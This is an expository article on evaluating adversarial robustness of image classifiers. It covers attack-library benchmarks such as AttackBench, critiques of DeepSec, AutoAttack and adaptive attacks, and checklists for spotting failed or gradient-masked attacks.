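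One way to check for such differences is to run several implementations with the same settings. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* makes this fairly easy for PGD by letting the user switch between the Foolbox, AdvLib and native SecML-Torch versions.

### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues compared implementations on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, AttackBench, covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from the original authors' code and six libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). They attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers on the full test set and four ImageNet classifiers on 5,000 random images. With few exceptions, they kept each implementation's default settings.

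AttackBench limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary PGD steps. A wrapper around the classifier counts the passes. Once the attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns zero gradients and correct predictions, so the attack can finish without crashing but can't improve. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial image found. This helps libraries that return only the last image, so the gaps in ordinary use could be larger than those in AttackBench.

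PGD and APGD use a fixed perturbation budget, ε, whereas some other attacks look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. To compare them, Cinà and colleagues ran the fixed-budget attacks at up to ten values of ε for each image. Under L-infinity, the search starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until it has one value that fails and one that works. It then narrows the gap between them.

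From the smallest successful changes they drew a curve of robust accuracy against ε. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly, which leaves a small area A under it. The optimality of an attack a on one classifier is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images, $A_*$ is the area for the best result on each image from any of the tested attacks, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which that combined attack has fooled the classifier on every image. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and $\varepsilon_0$ is 10 brightness levels, so that an attack that never succeeds has an area of 9. If the combined attack has an area of 3 and the attack under test has 4.2, its optimality is 4.8/6, or 80%. The overall score is the average over the classifiers.

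Optimality covers every budget up to $\varepsilon_0$, so a score of 80% does not mean that the attack finds 80% of the adversarial examples at 8/255. An attack that scores 100% may still miss adversarial examples, because the combined attack it is compared with may miss them too. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers uses k-Winners-Take-All, the noisy defence on which PGD with averaged gradients was far stronger than APGD. APGD still scores up to 95.8% optimality on this classifier, because none of the attacks in the comparison is much better.

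For L-infinity PGD on CIFAR-10, the libraries get these scores:

| Library | Undefended | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated | k-Winners-Take-All | Adversarially trained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.9% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 81.9% | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Foolbox | 95.4% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 76.0% | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Torchattacks | 88.6% | 94.5% | 85.1% | 80.9% | 97.8% | 89.4% |
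| DeepRobust | 86.0% | 94.7% | 85.4% | 81.7% | 97.9% | 89.1% |
| ART | 77.4% | 95.0% | 85.3% | 86.6% | 96.8% | 88.2% |

The libraries' averages are fairly close, but their ranking depends on the classifier. ART comes last on the undefended classifier, almost 20 points behind AdvLib, and first on two others. A fixed step size may explain part of this. Undefended classifiers usually fail at very small budgets, where Torchattacks' step of 2/255 is too coarse to find the smallest successful change. On the adversarially trained classifier, which needs larger changes, Torchattacks beats both AdvLib and Foolbox. An evaluator who tests only at 8/255 would not see the weakness at small budgets.

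AdvLib is also faster. On the undefended classifier it took 261 seconds, while the other four libraries took 696 to 799 seconds with about the same number of passes. It is the only one that accepts a different ε for each image in a batch, which suits AttackBench's search. This advantage would disappear in an ordinary test where all images have the same ε.

### Restarts, losses and an attack that never ran

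The most quoted figure from AttackBench is for APGD. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the benchmark, reports that the attack's optimality on CIFAR-10 drops from 90.9% in AdvLib to 26% in ART, but doesn't give the norm. The original AttackBench paper shows that the comparison is for L1, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, and that the 90.9% is for APGD's original code. AdvLib's scores on the five classifiers average about 81%. Under L-infinity the gap is much smaller, with 97.5% for the original code, 96.2% for AdvLib and 77.5% for ART.

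Cinà and colleagues attribute ART's low score to its default of five random starts, compared with one in the other two versions. With 2,000 passes split across ten values of ε, each value gets 200, enough for one run of 100 steps. If all five of ART's runs completed their 100 steps, they would use 1,000 passes on a single value, and the search would stop after two values. ART also makes about two forward passes for every backward pass, so on the undefended classifier it computed an average of 623 gradients per image, compared with 938 for the original code.

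Much of this penalty comes from the benchmark's rules. With a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255 and no limit on computation, five random starts should make the attack stronger. ART's score is a good reason to count passes when comparing attacks, but weak evidence that ART would overestimate robust accuracy in an ordinary evaluation.

APGD also showed a large gap on ImageNet under L-infinity, scoring 97% in AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain the 58-point gap, because the cross-entropy version scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, and DLR was usually the weaker loss on the robust ImageNet classifiers that Xie and colleagues tested. Cinà and colleagues' paper is also inconsistent about the L2 results. Its text gives AdvLib 95.9% and the original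 code 36.2%, but its table of top attacks groups the two implementations as having the same or very similar results.

The five programming errors that Cinà and colleagues list are all in attacks other than PGD:

- The original code for the B&B attack crashes if none of its starting images fools the classifier.
- In Torchattacks, DeepFool (which steps towards the nearest estimated boundary) fails on a batch if one label equals the number of classes.
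- Torchattacks' version of FAB, the boundary attack by Croce and Hein, crashes under L1 because the code has no case for that norm.
- ART has no untargeted version of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time.
- Foolbox's FMN, which searches for the smallest successful change, crashes during projection when the aim is to change as few pixels as possible.

Four of these problems stop the program and the fifth is a missing option, so users would probably notice them. It is harder to notice that the original FAB code and ART's Carlini–Wagner attack are slower than necessary. Both compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes when one is enough.

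A more troubling case appears only in the full results. On all five CIFAR-10 classifiers, Torchattacks' APGD made one forward pass and no backward pass, so it never computed a gradient. Its reported success rate on the undefended classifier was 5.2%, presumably from images the classifier already got wrong. An evaluator who trusted this result would report a robust accuracy of 94.8%. The fault may come from how AttackBench called the library, so it may not occur in ordinary use.

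An attack that changes nothing should have an optimality of zero under the formula, but the L-infinity tables list this one at between 56% and 66%. That is more than twice the 26% for ART's APGD under L1, which fooled the classifiers on nearly every image. The calculation seems to treat failed images in a way the formula doesn't show. Comparisons between attacks that almost always succeed are probably safe, but a low score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

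### DeepSec

Shared attack code can contain serious errors. DeepSec, an earlier common platform presented in *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, offered 16 attacks and 13 defences through one interface, and a leading security conference published its results in 2019. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, examined four attacks and one defence from the platform and found at least one significant flaw in each.

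| Attack | Success rate in DeepSec | Carlini's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66%, his own code on DeepSec's model |
| JSMA | 76% | 95%, CleverHans |
| Basic iterative method | 75.6% | 100%, earlier work |
| PGD | 82.4% | 100%, earlier work |

The first comparison is the most convincing because it uses the same model, whereas a different network might account for some of the gap in the last two. Carlini also ran DeepSec's FGSM 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. FGSM is deterministic, so the variation must have come from something else, such as the choice of images. DeepSec reported no error bars, and many of the differences between attacks in its tables were small enough that they could have come from this variation.

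DeepSec's adversarial training differed from the method of Mądry and colleagues in at least three ways. It included unaltered images in the loss, used a small network, and trained for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Carlini says the method needs a large network and 83 epochs. DeepSec ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above its version of this method, which contradicted earlier results.

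Other errors would have remained even if all the code had been correct. DeepSec created its adversarial images on an undefended model and tested the same images on each defence, so no attack used a defended model's gradients. It also judged each defence by its average accuracy across attacks, although a real attacker would use the most effective one. A defence that keeps 90% accuracy under nine weak attacks and 0% under a tenth averages 81%, so it ranks above a defence that keeps 60% under all ten.

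DeepSec reversed the ranking of two attacks by computing their success rates over different numbers of images. It reported a 39% success rate against adversarial training for LLC, a single-step attack towards the least likely class, and 16.3% for ILLC, its iterative version. But each rate included only images that had already fooled the undefended model, which were 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC on 163.

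Carlini recommends comparing any re-implementation with existing code. DeepSec had not done this, even though CleverHans had open-source versions of all the methods he checked. According to the Ecosyste.ms index entry *DEEPSEC*, the code had not changed since 21 May 2019 and still had 15 open issues when the index last copied it in August 2024.

### How mismatched code changes a ranking

A re-implementation doesn't need to be as flawed as DeepSec's to put two defences in the wrong order. Suppose the authors of defences A and B each use their own attack code, and someone later runs both attacks on both defences:

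| Defence | Accuracy under A's authors' code | Accuracy under B's authors' code |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56% | 48% |
| B | 55% | 52% |

The two papers would report 56% for A and 52% for B, so A would appear better by four points. Under the stronger attack, B is better by four points. The published numbers are valid upper bounds, but A's is eight points too high, while B's may be almost exact.

Testing both defences with the same code doesn't always rank them correctly. If both groups had used the weaker attack, A would still have come out one point ahead, because that attack overestimates A's robustness by more than B's. This can happen whenever a defence interferes with one particular attack, as very large logits do with cross-entropy PGD. A shared attack gives the right order only if its error is small or about the same for every defence.

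### Standard tests and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is designed to keep that error small by combining different attacks with fixed settings. Its standard version runs APGD with cross-entropy, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, a targeted version of FAB, and Square Attack, which alters random square patches and uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. DLR can work where cross-entropy fails, and Square Attack may still succeed when gradients are useless.

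The AttackBench results show why testing with a single attack is not enough. FAB's original code has an L-infinity optimality above 95% on four of the CIFAR-10 classifiers, but only 0.8% on the one that uses k-Winners-Take-All. The original targeted APGD gets 94.7% on that same classifier.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank classifiers at fixed budgets, so every entry faces the same attacks. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that do not suit this test, namely those with random predictions, those whose gradients are generally zero and those that run an optimisation for each prediction. They also accept lower robust accuracy figures from other attacks, so an entry's figure can fall after it joins the leaderboard. Cinà and colleagues object to testing at a single budget because researchers may develop defences that do well at that budget but poorly at slightly larger ones.

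The more fundamental objection is that a fixed set of attacks cannot account for how a new defence works. In an adaptive attack, the evaluator studies the defence and designs an attack for it, as Tramèr and colleagues did for the detector by Yu and colleagues. AutoAttack tests only whether the predicted label changes and has no step for evading a detector.

Before AutoAttack existed, Carlini and DeepSec's developers argued about whether attacks should be adapted to each defence. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), an issue on DeepSec's code page, Carlini wrote that a proper evaluation has to adapt them, especially since many of the tested defences masked gradients. A DeepSec developer replied that the DeepSec paper had stated its assumption that the attacker knows the model but not the defence. He added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the evaluator's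 skill, and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. Carlini answered that the paper's abstract and conclusions should also have stated the assumption. A speaker at another conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that existing defences work against attackers with full knowledge.

Results from adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill, which makes them a poor basis for ranking many defences. A defence could wrongly rank below another just because a better attacker spent more time on it. But nobody can prove that a standard attack is the best one either, and each additional image fooled within the perturbation budget lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, however the evaluator found the adversarial example. Researchers proposing a new defence can therefore run AutoAttack for a comparable figure, then report the lower accuracy if an adaptive attack designed for their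 defence fools the classifier on more images.

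## How to tell a robust model from a failing attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, used mistakes in published evaluations to draw up a checklist for telling a robust classifier from a failed attack. They warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, gave a counterexample to a popular five-item test for masked gradients. Passing a check rules out only particular faults, so it helps to know what each check can miss. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort.

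### Compare the two losses

The first check is to run the attack with cross-entropy and with the logit margin, keeping everything else the same. In the earlier tests on 54 classifiers, the margin loss beat cross-entropy by more than five points on only three. A gap that large is a good reason to inspect the code, although cross-entropy can also do worse because its gradient gives a worse direction. The comparison can reveal a missing sign or a saturated softmax, since both usually hurt cross-entropy more. It does not detect faults that weaken both attacks equally, such as too few steps or a layer with no derivative.

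Comparing the two losses is more informative when there are only two classes. Sign attacks from the same starting point should then take the same steps with either loss, so any gap in the results must come from the code or from rounding. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied two-class models that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation, and switching to a margin loss solved the problem.

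### Log the gradients

At each step, the evaluator should record the length of every image's gradient and whether all its entries are exactly zero. Mahmood and colleagues counted zero gradients during 20 steps of PGD. For one ResNet, the first gradient was zero on all 500 filled bubbles and all 500 blank ones. For a smaller network, it was zero on all 500 filled bubbles but none of the blank ones, so the evaluator should count zero gradients separately for each class. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see this failure in networks without a defence, but Lee and Chandrakasan had reported the same kind of failure in ordinarily trained networks five years earlier.

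Gradients that are exactly zero suggest rounding or a layer whose derivative is zero. Tiny nonzero gradients matter mainly if the code doesn't take the gradient's sign. Counting zeros misses gradients that rounding has distorted but not reduced to zero. For example, one of the ballot images with a nonzero gradient had a lead of 36.6 logits, well above the lead of about 17 at which 32-bit arithmetic drops the true class from the gradient. Logging the lead as well would identify such cases.

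Evaluators can also compare the change in loss that the gradient predicts with the actual change after a small change to the input. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence, does this in ten random directions per image and reports a median gradient length of 1.67 and mismatches of mostly 0.001 to 0.01. If these mismatches are absolute differences, they are not reassuring, because with a gradient of that length the slope in a random direction would typically be only about 0.004 for a standard ImageNet input. The mismatch would be easier to judge if it were reported as a fraction of the slope.

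### Rescale the loss, then the logits

Multiplying the loss by 1,000 should leave a sign attack almost unchanged, because the factor doesn't change the gradient's sign. The evaluator should fix the random seed so that the starting points stay the same. If the results differ greatly, the gradient's size is affecting the step length. The test doesn't detect a saturated softmax, because the gradient is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 1,000. It also doesn't detect code that divides the gradient by its length over the whole batch, because the division cancels the factor.

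Dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, as Croce and Hein did, tests for a saturated softmax. A large fall in robust accuracy suggests that the original attack was failing numerically. A change of a few points is harder to interpret, because the division also changes the direction of the cross-entropy gradient. The test doesn't help with a margin attack that uses sign steps, because its steps are the same at any logit scale.

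### A worked diagnosis from an invented log

The following log is invented. Two evaluators attack two undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with 95% accuracy on unaltered images. Both evaluators start from the original image and take 40 steps of size 2/255, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Invented log entry | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, cross-entropy | 88% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy, margin | 2% | 1% |
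| Median length of first cross-entropy gradient | 0.007 | 0 |
| Correctly classified images with an all-zero first gradient | 0% | 95% |
| Cross-entropy multiplied by 1,000 | 11% | 90% |
| Cross-entropy with logits divided by 100 | 95% | 3% |
| Pixel values at the edge of the budget, cross-entropy | 1% | 5% |

Both runs have a very large gap between the losses, and the cross-entropy attack barely changes most pixels in either run. These entries show that there is a problem but don't show its cause.

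In run A, no gradient is zero, and multiplying the loss by 1,000 cuts robust accuracy from 88% to 11%. That factor would not affect an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, so the code is not taking the sign. Dividing the logits by 100 weakens the attack further because it also divides the gradient by 100, and the steps were already too small for most images.

In run B, most gradients are exactly zero, and multiplying the loss by a constant has no effect. Dividing the logits restores the attack, which suggests that the softmax is saturated. Evaluator B can keep the sign step and switch to the margin loss. Evaluator A should add the sign step and rerun the attack with both losses, because the margin attack also lacked it.

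### Measure the saved images

A separate script should load the final images and check that no pixel value differs from the original by more than the budget ε, with both measured on the same scale. The attack in the first version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* failed this check, with changes up to ten times too large. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a second script tests them on the original defence.

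Most pixel values should also reach the edge of the budget, as they did in Yang and colleagues' tests of the sign attack. If few do, this suggests that the attack isn't taking the sign of the gradient, takes too few steps, or applies the budget to standardised pixels. The largest change to any pixel value can be misleading on its own after a random start, because at least one of an image's 3,072 values will almost certainly begin near the edge. Values can reach the edge by moving in the wrong direction, so a high share there doesn't show that the gradients are useful.

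### Add steps and restarts

Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to check that the attack doesn't succeed more often. They also recommend trying random starting points at least once, and say that ten or more have worked well. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect most white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps with a step size of one brightness level, but they cite a case that needed a million steps.

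Running more steps can reveal that an attack stopped too early, but it makes no difference when the gradients are zero. A gradient-free attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs, can help detect this second problem. It should almost always do worse than PGD, so if it succeeds on images where PGD fails, that is strong evidence of masked gradients. Its failure is weaker evidence of robustness, especially for classifiers with random predictions, which often defeat such attacks.

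### Raise the budget until accuracy should reach zero

Robust accuracy should fall as the perturbation budget ε grows. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same mid-grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing. At ε = 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, and a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. The step size has to grow with ε, because forty steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by only 80 brightness levels, which is not enough to turn white into mid-grey.

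*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of models with quantum attention, makes this kind of check a condition for claiming robustness. PGD must fool the model at a budget of 3, twenty times the largest budget in the main test, and the loss must never fall as the budget grows. All 50 evaluated cases passed, but the study used only one example for each. The loss condition was also very easy to meet, because the reported curve carries the best result from each budget over to the larger ones. In the separate PGD runs, the loss fell at some point in 5 of 40 cases.

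An attack that works at a very large budget can still fail at a small one. Against the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence, an unbounded attack could turn a blank image into something that looked like a cat, which suggested that the gradients were useful. But AutoAttack left 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, while attacks adapted to the defence left only 11%.

### Run a second implementation

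A second implementation with the same settings can expose coding errors, and AttackBench shows how much implementations of the same attack can differ. The evaluator should compare the two image by image as well as by total accuracy. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, one group's PGD attack left 11.3% accuracy and another group's APGD attack left 13.8%. Accuracy was 10.9% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded, so a large error in just one of the attacks is unlikely.

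Two attack implementations can agree because they share an error. Two cross-entropy attacks will both fail on a saturated softmax, and Pintor and colleagues found four libraries whose attacks return the last image even when an earlier one fooled the model. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* by testing the attack on a classifier they know is vulnerable.

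One way to test an attack is to replace only the network's last layer. For each test image, a new two-class layer is trained to separate slightly altered copies of the image from random points at the edge of the perturbation budget. Each of those edge points is then an adversarial example, so a good attack should find one. The test also includes random guessing, to check that the task isn't too easy.

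Zimmermann and colleagues examined 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed this test for 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed on only 60% of images. Passing doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough. For example, because the test uses only two classes, it can't show whether cross-entropy would give a poor attack direction when there are many rival classes.

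### Indicators of Attack Failure

Pintor and colleagues turned several of these checks into automatic warnings. Their *Indicators of Attack Failure* links six faults to measurements that code can take during or after an attack:

| Fault | Warning sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing gradients | The gradient is zero or the code cannot compute it | Approximate the faulty part, or use the logits directly |
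| 2. Noisy gradients | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at nearby random points | Average over random draws |
| 3. Discarded success | An earlier image fooled the classifier but the last one does not | Return the best image |
| 4. Unfinished attack | The last ten steps gave at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| 5. Failed transfer | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real defence | Attack every part of the defence |
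| 6. Stuck attack | An attack with no budget limit fails | Change the loss |

They recommend checking for faults 1 and 2 on a few images before the main attack, and for faults 3 to 5 afterwards. If the attack still fails without any warning, the evaluator should test for fault 6.

They applied the indicators to seven defences with 100 images each. The accuracies below are for the original attack and the repaired one:

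| Defence | Faults in the original attack | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| One of Yu and colleagues' detectors | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, attacked through a stand-in | 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

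The indicators raised no warnings for PGD on an ordinary classifier, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. With 100 images, a difference of a few points could be chance, but most of these drops are far larger.

The real cases follow the same pattern as the invented log. Distillation saturates the softmax, and the attack on it triggered the zero-gradient warning. The original attacks on Yu and colleagues' detector and on Deep Neural Rejection did not take the sign of the gradient. They triggered no zero-gradient warning, but they had not converged.

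The result for Yu and colleagues' detector is also close to the experiment missing from the dispute over its sign. The repair restored the sign but also doubled the steps from 50 to 100. In the two-class model from earlier, doubling the steps lets an unsigned cross-entropy attack overcome a lead only about 0.7 logits larger, so the sign is the likelier cause of most of the drop from 77% to 1%.

Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a class for suspicious images, is an exception to the usual advice about losses. APGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with the margin-based DLR loss. The classifier often gave all classes nearly equal scores, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. A large gap between the results for two losses can therefore indicate a problem with the margin-based loss, as well as with cross-entropy.

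Pintor and colleagues also tested six published robust classifiers and got the warning for a stuck attack on all of them. On five, the unbounded attack failed for two to five of the ten images they checked. They call these evaluations unreliable, but did not follow up with a stronger attack that lowered the accuracies at 8/255. The warning is a good reason to try other losses, but it doesn't show how far off the original figures were. Pintor and colleagues also caution that an evaluation with no warnings can still miss adversarial examples.

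### Smooth loss curves

An evaluator might take comfort from a loss that rises steadily and then levels off. Durgule recorded such curves for three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2:

| Training | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
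| Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.1 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, budget 0.2 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Under attacks with a budget of 0.1, the average loss of the two adversarially trained networks followed similar curves, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. This is unsurprising, because their robust accuracies at that budget differ by only 2.3 points. Durgule contrasts the curves with the networks' 60-point gap in robust accuracy, but that gap is at a budget of 0.2.

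The ordinary network is better evidence that a smooth loss curve doesn't establish robustness. Its average loss also rose steadily and levelled off, but its robust accuracy was zero. A smooth curve may show that the optimiser is making progress, but it reveals little about whether the classifier can resist the attack. This evidence is modest because it comes from one author and one small architecture, and averages can hide individual images on which the attack stalls.

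### What a paper needs to report

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code and trained model, along with every attack setting and how they chose it. For a PGD result, readers need at least the following, as well as the norm and budget:

- **Loss:** the exact formula, including any confidence constant or scaling of the logits, and whether the attack is targeted.
- **Normalisation:** whether the code takes the sign, divides by each image's gradient length, or uses the raw gradient.
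- **Step size:** its value on the same pixel scale as the budget, and any schedule for changing it.
- **Steps:** the number per run, and any rule for stopping early.
- **Restarts:** the number of runs, how each one starts, and whether one success counts the image as broken.
- **Image returned:** the last image, the one with the highest loss, or any that fooled the classifier.
- **Library version:** the exact version of the attack library and deep learning framework, with any changes to the code.
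- **Numerical precision:** the number format, including any reduced-precision mode on the graphics card.

The last item is easy to overlook because the hardware may use less precision than the code suggests. Mahmood and colleagues point out that PyTorch uses the TF32 format by default for convolutions on recent Nvidia cards. TF32 stores 10 bits of each number's fraction, compared with 23 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. They expect this to make zero gradients more common, so the same attack code could give different results on different machines.
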